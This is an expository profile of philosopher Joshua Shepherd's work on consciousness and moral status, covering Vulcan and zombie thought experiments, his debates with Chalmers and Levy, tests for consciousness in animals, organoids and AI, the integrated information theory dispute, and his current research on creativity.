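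Veit and Browning object that he relies on intuition here after criticising others for doing so, and that there is no agreement on what belongs on the list of goods. Their better objection is that the list doesn't settle who can benefit from those goods. Knowledge may be good for a conscious person without being good for a system that has no experiences, so one can accept the whole list and still hold that only sentient beings have moral status. To answer this, Shepherd would have to show that things can go well or badly *for* the sophisticated creature, but his examples mostly appeal to our intuition that they can.

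*Do You Mind?* (2023) is more favourable to Shepherd. It begins by describing his case for considering a wider range of psychological features as "defensible" and, according to its subtitle, offers "neurocentric criteria" for assessing the cognitive functions that bear on how we treat other organisms. Such criteria might help answer Veit and Browning's complaint that Shepherd never says what besides consciousness should count, a task he concedes he mostly leaves for later. Criteria based on nervous systems would presumably be less useful for a being like Klara.

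None of the three arguments shows that a non-conscious being has moral status, and Shepherd doesn't claim that they do. He reports that they have made him less confident that consciousness is necessary for moral status, though he still finds the idea intuitive. He argues that when the stakes are high and confidence is low, policymakers should be willing to compromise, even if they think consciousness is probably necessary.

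In practice, regulators writing rules to protect animals would have to consider evidence of things like planning and relationships as well as sentience. They might also have to change the rules for research on brain tissue. Shepherd cites DishBrain, a system of living neurons on an electrode array that showed signs of learning in a simulated game of Pong. A regulator who asked only whether such a system was conscious might miss other features that matter.

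### Vulcans, zombies and the 2024 article

In *Sentience, Vulcans, and zombies* (2024), Shepherd compares three views. *Valence sentientism*, which he defended in 2018, is the view that only beings capable of good or bad feelings have moral status. *Broad sentientism* is the view that consciousness of any kind is necessary and sufficient for moral status. *Non-necessitarianism* is the view that consciousness may be sufficient but isn't necessary.

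The test case is the Vulcan, which the philosopher David Chalmers adapted from *Star Trek*. A Vulcan is conscious but never feels anything good or bad. It may still want to advance science or help its neighbours, and it pursues these goals because it judges them worthwhile.

Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan. David DeGrazia, a philosopher who defends valence sentientism, considers similar beings and concludes that nothing is at stake for them, because they don't care emotionally whether they succeed. Shepherd finds both reactions somewhat compelling, but the longer he thinks about Vulcans, the less sure he is of valence sentientism.

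Shepherd thinks broad sentientists have trouble explaining why Vulcans would matter morally. They can't say that any experience is valuable, because a creature whose only experience was of slight brightness would not seem to matter. Richer experience may not be enough either. He imagines brain tissue that has a vivid stream of visual experience but no interests, and doubts that it would have moral status. Birch suggests that a Vulcan matters because it consciously registers whether its interests are being met, but a zombie could register the same facts without experiencing anything.

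Shepherd thinks the broad sentientist's best option is to say that consciousness puts us in direct contact with valuable things. This resembles his own earlier idea of presence, though he now discusses that idea in the third person and sets it aside with the words "whatever the plausibility of that view". But there are other kinds of contact. A zombie could presumably know that a painting is beautiful or that self-sacrifice is noble, and act on that knowledge. Anyone who thinks Vulcans matter because they are in contact with valuable things should explain why a zombie's knowledge doesn't count.

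The other obvious explanation is that Vulcans matter because they are agents with their own plans and goals, but zombies have plans and goals too. Luke Roelofs, who thinks moral status requires conscious motivation, objects that our empathy with zombies rests on a mistake, since zombies claim to have feelings they lack. In reply, Shepherd imagines a non-conscious Vulcan that makes no such claim and asks us only to respect its plans. He can't find a good reason to respect a conscious Vulcan's plans but ignore this one's.

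The argument challenges only people who have given up valence sentientism because of Vulcans. Someone who agrees with DeGrazia can say that neither Vulcans nor zombies matter morally. Shepherd says he is "very tempted" to think that a zombie who knows and pursues what is valuable deserves moral consideration. In his conclusion, though, he writes that none of the three views compels "unwavering support" and that all three are reasonable to hold. He thinks non-necessitarianism has an advantage over broad sentientism because it can appeal to agency, but he does not adopt it.

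### Chalmers on the same cases

Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, is far more certain about Vulcans. He calls the view that moral status requires good or bad feelings "near-obviously false" and thinks killing a Vulcan is roughly as bad as killing a human. He imagines people whose feelings are extremely faint. If they matter as much as anyone else, it would be strange if a Vulcan, who feels only slightly less, didn't matter at all. If they matter only a little, then people with a narrow emotional range matter less than other people, which he finds monstrous. Valence sentientists could reply that moral status depends on whether a being can feel at all, not on how much it can feel, but they would still have to explain why such a small difference is so important.

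Chalmers is less certain about zombies. He would save one conscious human over five zombies. His intuitions are unclear about choosing between a single conscious chicken and a planet of zombies, but in practice he would save the zombies, because even a small chance that they matter makes killing them too risky. This is close to Shepherd's 2023 argument that policy should allow for doubt about whether consciousness is necessary.

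Chalmers also accepts that zombies may have desires, but his intuition is that such desires give a being moral status only if it is conscious. To explain why, he suggests that nothing can be meaningful to a being without consciousness, perhaps because consciousness acquaints us with reality, and he refers to Shepherd on this point. Shepherd had asked broad sentientists to develop this kind of explanation. But Chalmers calls his explanation speculative, and someone who thinks a zombie's projects matter will probably deny that those projects must be meaningful to the zombie in this sense.

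The disagreement could have practical consequences for AI. Chalmers thinks some AI systems may have conscious perception and thought before any have conscious feelings. On Shepherd's 2018 account, the mental life of such a system would have no value in its own right, however well the system reasoned. Chalmers thinks the system might have full moral status. If non-necessitarianism is true, an AI system's plans might matter even if it had no experiences at all.

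## With whom has he worked, and what is he doing now?

Years before Shepherd began to doubt that consciousness is necessary for moral status, Neil Levy, a philosopher at Macquarie University in Sydney and at Oxford, was arguing that minds without experience might matter morally. According to Shepherd's CV, he and Levy were both investigators on the project "Attentional Control and Self-Control", which ran from 2015 to 2017 with 240,767 US dollars from the John Templeton Foundation. The psychologist Glyn Humphreys led it. Shepherd later wrote a paper on attention with Humphreys and Alejandra Sel, another member of the team, and a chapter on self-control with Sel alone. He also wrote about ethics with Levy.

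### Consciousness and morality

In *Consciousness and Morality*, a chapter for an Oxford handbook, Shepherd and Levy (2020) discuss how consciousness might affect moral status, responsibility for our actions, and moral knowledge.

They begin their discussion of moral status with patients who are awake after a brain injury but respond to nothing. In 2006 the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and his colleagues asked one such patient to imagine playing tennis and then visiting every room of a house. The patient's brain scans looked just like those of healthy volunteers. Many people took this as a sign that the patient was conscious and therefore had a higher moral status than they had thought. Levy doubts that following instructions is strong enough evidence of consciousness to outweigh the patient's lack of any visible response.

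The two authors say they are "of two minds" about why consciousness would matter here. Levy's answer is *access consciousness*. Information is access conscious if a creature can use it to reason, plan and control its behavior, whether or not having it feels like anything. Levy thinks a serious interest in staying alive requires plans for the future and some concern for how one's life goes, and that both depend on access consciousness. In his view, feelings alone would give a being an interest in pleasant experiences, but not in having a life.

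In the chapter's discussion of responsibility, Shepherd and Levy consider experiments that seem to show that our conscious decisions come too late to matter. In one, researchers used brain activity to predict which of two buttons people would press, on average seven seconds in advance, and were right about 60 per cent of the time. Shepherd and Levy reply that if our decisions were final seven seconds in advance, nobody could drive a car, because drivers constantly react to things that happened a moment ago. The brain activity probably reflects an inclination that the person can still overrule. This fits the 60 per cent accuracy well, since guessing would give 50.

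Ordinary forgetting is a harder case. Angela Smith, a moral philosopher, describes someone who forgets a friend's birthday and seems blameworthy, although she was not conscious of any fact that should have made her call. Levy holds that people are directly responsible for an action only if they have access to the facts that give it its moral significance, since otherwise they can't weigh it against their own values. On this view the forgetful friend has an excuse, which many people will find too generous. The chapter adds that phenomenal consciousness might also matter to responsibility, if experience puts us in touch with our reasons for acting.

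This leads to the topic of moral knowledge. The philosopher Preston Werner imagines two people, Norma and Pathos, who see some youths pouring petrol on a cat. Pathos has an empathy deficit. Werner argues that only Norma's experience presents the act as bad, and concludes that we can sometimes perceive moral facts. But a shooting in an alley may look exactly the same whether it is murder or self-defence. One possible answer, which Shepherd and Levy take from Elijah Chudnoff, is that perception works together with intuition. For example, someone might see that a stranger needs help and also have the intuition that people in need ought to get help.

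Shepherd and Levy tentatively suggest that experience that presents things as good or bad links consciousness to morality in all three areas. This is close to the central claim of Shepherd's 2018 book. They also say that an "anti-phenomenalist thread" runs through the chapter, and much of it comes from Levy.

### Levy's case against phenomenal consciousness

In *The value of consciousness* (2014), Levy argued that functional and representational properties, such as what a mental state does and what it is about, can explain much of what matters to us and about us. A creature might have these properties without phenomenal consciousness. A zombie could, for example, want things and get them, or have friends and achievements. Levy even suggested that it could be happy, because people absorbed in a difficult task often report great satisfaction and little awareness of their experiences. This point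 is weak, since we can have an experience without attending to it.

Levy has since applied the view to insects. In *It might not matter very much whether insects are conscious* (2020), he grants that the evidence that insects are conscious is better than most people think, but says a reasonable person can still doubt it. He would rather base moral standing on mental states whose existence is less open to doubt.

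In *Consciousness Ain't All That*, Levy (2024) challenges the thought experiment that has most persuaded philosophers that phenomenal consciousness is what makes life worth living. In Uriah Kriegel's version, God offers you astonishing success on condition that you never feel anything again. Kriegel thinks that accepting would be no better for him than being destroyed and replaced by a duplicate. Levy answers that Homer's heroes, who prized glory above life, might well have accepted for their own sakes, so our reluctance may reflect our culture more than what is actually valuable.

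He also thinks defenders of phenomenal consciousness tend to praise it for features it shares with access consciousness. Some say phenomenal consciousness gives us dignity because it is private. But if Levy is thinking about giraffes, nobody else knows until he tells them, whether or not the thought feels like anything.

Part of the article is about Shepherd's 2018 book. Levy believes it is acceptable to trap mice to protect grain that people depend on, and he asks how this could be right if moral status rests on experience. Mice are almost certainly conscious, and for all we know other animals have richer experiences than we do. The mantis shrimp, for example, has between 12 and 16 kinds of light-sensitive cell for colour vision, while humans have three. Shepherd had said that evaluative spaces differ in so many ways that ranking them is rarely appropriate. Levy replies that if this is right,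 nothing in the theory could justify putting people before mice.

Levy's second complaint concerns differences between people. Shepherd expected that someone with poorer experiences in one area would often make up for it in another. Levy points out that advantages may instead accumulate. A person who gets more out of music as a child is more likely to study it, and will then get still more out of it. Wealth would widen the gap, because it buys time to develop one's capacities.

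This second complaint is better because it uses Shepherd's own account of what makes experience valuable. The argument about mice assumes that humans matter more than other animals, and Shepherd's value-first approach deliberately avoids starting from that assumption. Levy takes no stand on whether we should keep it. He has shown that Shepherd's theory might require us to give it up, but someone who already doubts it could accept that.

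By 2024 Shepherd's and Levy's views were much closer than they had been in 2018, though the order of publication doesn't show that Levy changed his mind. Both now take seriously the idea that a being could have moral status without phenomenal consciousness, and Levy notes in a footnote that Shepherd has become more sympathetic to it. Levy adds that phenomenal consciousness may still be sufficient for moral status, whereas Shepherd, in his article on Vulcans, thinks that cases of very simple experience without feeling suggest it is not. Levy came to the idea by trying to explain why some creatures matter more than others, and Shepherd by worrying about how little we know of non-conscious minds and about what to say of Vulcans. Levy is also more confident. He suspects that dissecting an intelligent robot child would wrong it almost as much as dissecting a human one, and he expects that we will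 probably have good reason to treat AI systems as moral beings soon. Shepherd still thought, in his own 2024 article, that valence sentientists could defend their position.

### Other partners

Shepherd has worked with Myrto Mylopoulos, a philosopher at Carleton, on how much of our action consciousness guides. Their 2021 paper "Unconscious perception and central coordinating agency" answers sceptics who say that unconscious perception does not exist. The sceptics accept that the brain processes things we are not aware of, but they attribute this processing to a subsystem rather than to the person. Shepherd and Mylopoulos try to specify when a state is available to the whole agent for guiding behaviour, and argue that some unconscious states seem to qualify, drawing on studies of eye movements, skilled typing and the vision that guides our hands. Shepherd returns to this work in his article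 on zombies, where it matters whether a being could adjust its actions rationally without experience. A newer paper with Mylopoulos and Elisabeth Pacherie is about the format in which the mind represents movements.

J. Adam Carter, who works on the theory of knowledge, is Shepherd's main collaborator on whether acting requires knowing. In a paper in *Ergo*, they reject the principle that to do something intentionally you must know that you are doing it. Donald Davidson had already challenged this principle with the example of a man who presses hard on a stack of paper, hoping to make ten carbon copies. He may be making them intentionally even though he doubts that he is succeeding. Carter and Shepherd offer a new case, in which the agent's control over the action is clearer. They conclude that someone can act intentionally even when they would fail too often in similar circumstances to count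 as knowing. For instance, a footballer who scores seven penalties out of ten can score intentionally without knowing, as she strikes the ball, that it is going in.

Shepherd taught a summer seminar at Kyoto University in 2017. In 2022 he published two papers with the Japanese philosophers Tsutomu Sawai and Takuya Niikawa on brain organoids, which are small pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells. One paper maps the ethical issues they raise. The other, "Human brain organoids and consciousness", addresses the problem that there is no accepted way to tell whether an organoid is conscious. As a precaution, it recommends treating organoids as conscious if we are unsure and could otherwise harm them. We then have to ask what kinds of experience they could have, because a capacity for pain would matter far more than a faint sensation of light.

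His work with Tim Bayne, a philosopher at Monash University, began with a different question, what consciousness is for. Carleton University's *Professor Joshua Shepherd awarded CIFAR funding* (2020) announced a grant to Shepherd, Bayne and the psychologist Robert Kentridge for a project on the functions of consciousness. The grant, worth 25,000 Canadian dollars, led to a workshop in London in 2022. The *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* has accepted Shepherd and Bayne's paper "How to think about the functions of consciousness". In talks on the subject, Shepherd has described his approach as "capacity-based", which suggests that he looks for the mental capacities consciousness supports rather than one function it always has.

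### How could we test for consciousness?

Bayne also led a larger group from CIFAR's programme on brain, mind and consciousness. The group's paper, *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond* (2024), is about how we could find out which beings are conscious. Its 13 authors include Shepherd, Owen and Seth.

They call any procedure for telling whether something is phenomenally conscious a *C-test*. Owen's tennis task is one. Another measures how a patient sniffs at pleasant and unpleasant smells, and a third checks whether an AI system cut off from outside information spontaneously comes up with ideas about inner experience. Few people expect one test to work for everything.

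A good test for consciousness rarely passes something that is not conscious (high *specificity*) and rarely fails something that is (high *sensitivity*). A test can have one without the other. A patient who imagines tennis on request is very probably conscious, but a conscious patient may fail because she can't hear the instructions. The authors think the test would have the opposite problem with AI systems. Plenty of unconscious systems might follow commands, so we would learn little from a pass.

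It is hard to find out how accurate a test for consciousness is, since we have no independent way to check who is conscious. We could argue that a new test is a version of one we already trust, as imagining tennis when asked is a version of following a doctor's instructions. But this works only for groups in which we already trust the original. We could also rely on a scientific theory of consciousness, but there are at least 22 serious ones, and they conflict most about the beings least like us. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* raises the same difficulty for AI, where different theories may lead to contradictory verdicts.

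The authors prefer a third method, which treats consciousness as a *natural kind*, a grouping in nature with a shared underlying basis. They compare this method with the history of the thermometer. People first judged heat by touch, then built instruments that broadly agreed with those judgements, and eventually trusted the instruments enough to correct the judgements.

To test for consciousness, researchers would start with healthy adults, who can say what they experience, and look for tests whose results agree with one another. They would then try those tests on a neighbouring group, such as unresponsive patients or infants, and add new tests suited to that group. They would put more trust in tests that kept agreeing and less in those that didn't, even when testing healthy adults. They could then try the revised set on the next group, and eventually on animals, organoids and AI systems.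 If a patient imagined tennis on command but showed no sign of following the plot of a film, researchers would have to ask which test had been more reliable in that group and in similar ones.

It is unclear which groups are neighbours. A newborn baby's nervous system is more like ours than an adult octopus's is, but the octopus might be closer to us on some measures of mental ability. A more serious problem is that consciousness in other beings may have a different basis from ours, in which case a method that begins with humans would miss it. Bayne and colleagues call this challenge serious, and reply in part that we have no evidence yet of more than one basis. That reply is not very reassuring, because a method that looks for human-like consciousness is unlikely to find any other kind.

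In a letter to the same journal, Brown and colleagues, including Jonathan Birch, urged researchers to study animals. Bayne, Seth and colleagues (2024) replied in *Animals and the iterative natural kind strategy* that the letter raised important questions, but that they were unsure how much the two groups really disagreed.

Shepherd thinks better tests for consciousness (C-tests) would only partly settle which beings have moral status. If consciousness is not necessary for moral status, a being could have that status even if it failed every reliable C-test.

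### The quarrel over integrated information theory

In September 2023 Shepherd joined a heated dispute about the science of consciousness when he and 123 co-authors published an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. The theory identifies consciousness with a certain kind of cause-and-effect structure in a physical system, not with what the system does, so it seems to imply that some very simple devices are conscious. Shepherd and his co-authors objected to news coverage that presented the theory as well tested, and said that experiments had not tested its central claims. *Nature* and *The Atlantic* both covered the dispute.

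A longer version, "What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?", came out in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025. By Shepherd's count it had 103 authors. The journal printed two responses with it. In one, Giulio Tononi, who first proposed the theory, and his colleagues described the dispute as a clash between two paradigms. They said their critics start from the functions the brain performs, while their own theory starts from experience. In the other, Alex Gomez-Marin and Anil Seth said they wanted the field to move beyond accusations of pseudoscience. Seth had written the paper on C-tests with Shepherd a year earlier.

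That paper also favourably assesses a test inspired by the disputed theory, the magnetic-pulse index that Shepherd discussed in 2021. This is consistent, because measures of this kind have worked well across sleep, anaesthesia and coma, and such results can justify trusting a test even if the theory behind it is wrong. But the test's success suggests that a theory can be useful to science before anyone knows how to test its core, which is a reason to be careful with the word "pseudoscience".

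### Creativity and current work

Shepherd remains an ICREA professor at UAB, and his main subject is now creativity. In his 2024 report to ICREA, he says this interest grew out of his work on agency and control. Creative work is a natural problem for someone with his theory, because if control means that behaviour reliably matches a plan, it is puzzling how anyone could control the making of something they haven't yet thought of. He was giving talks on improvisation by 2021, well before he had funding for the topic.

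The Templeton World Charity Foundation gave 260,000 US dollars for "The composition of creative intelligence", a project that LOGOS dates from 1 July 2024 to 30 June 2026. The grant paid for a postdoctoral researcher, Andrea Rivadulla-Duró, who has since taken a post in Copenhagen. Shepherd and Rivadulla-Duró organised a conference in Barcelona in October 2025 and co-wrote "Intention, control, and the feeling of commitment" (2026).

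One theme of the project is cognitive flexibility, the ability to switch between tasks or ways of thinking. Shepherd may not be convinced that it contributes to creativity. He called one talk "Cognitive flexibility and creativity: A hot mess", and in another he asked whether flexibility supports creativity at all. He has discussed "agentive fragmentation" in creative work in several other talks.

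Between January and April 2026 he gave a talk called "Creativity, AI, and agentic scaffolding" in London, Utah, Ottawa and California. In the study of the mind, *scaffolding* usually means outside support for thinking, such as notes, tools or other people, so the talk seems to be about AI as a support for creative work. "Agentic" could mean that the support is itself an agent, or that it helps the person act as one.

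Shepherd still works on his older subjects. In a 2026 paper, he, Kristina Krasich and others report that control and effort differ across kinds of mental action, and he has a paper with Chiara Brozzo on how avoiding effort contributes to procrastination. His CV, which runs to April 2026, lists no successor to the Templeton grant, but it includes a share in a CIFAR grant of 50,000 Canadian dollars for "Novel methods in mind-reading, at scale". In the 2024 report, he said he planned to study the psychology of creativity further, along with the social significance of creative practices.

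Since spring 2021 he has also been an area editor at *Ergo* and an associate editor at *Philosophical Explorations*, a journal about mind and action. He referees often, and has reviewed 31 papers for the journal *Synthese* alone.
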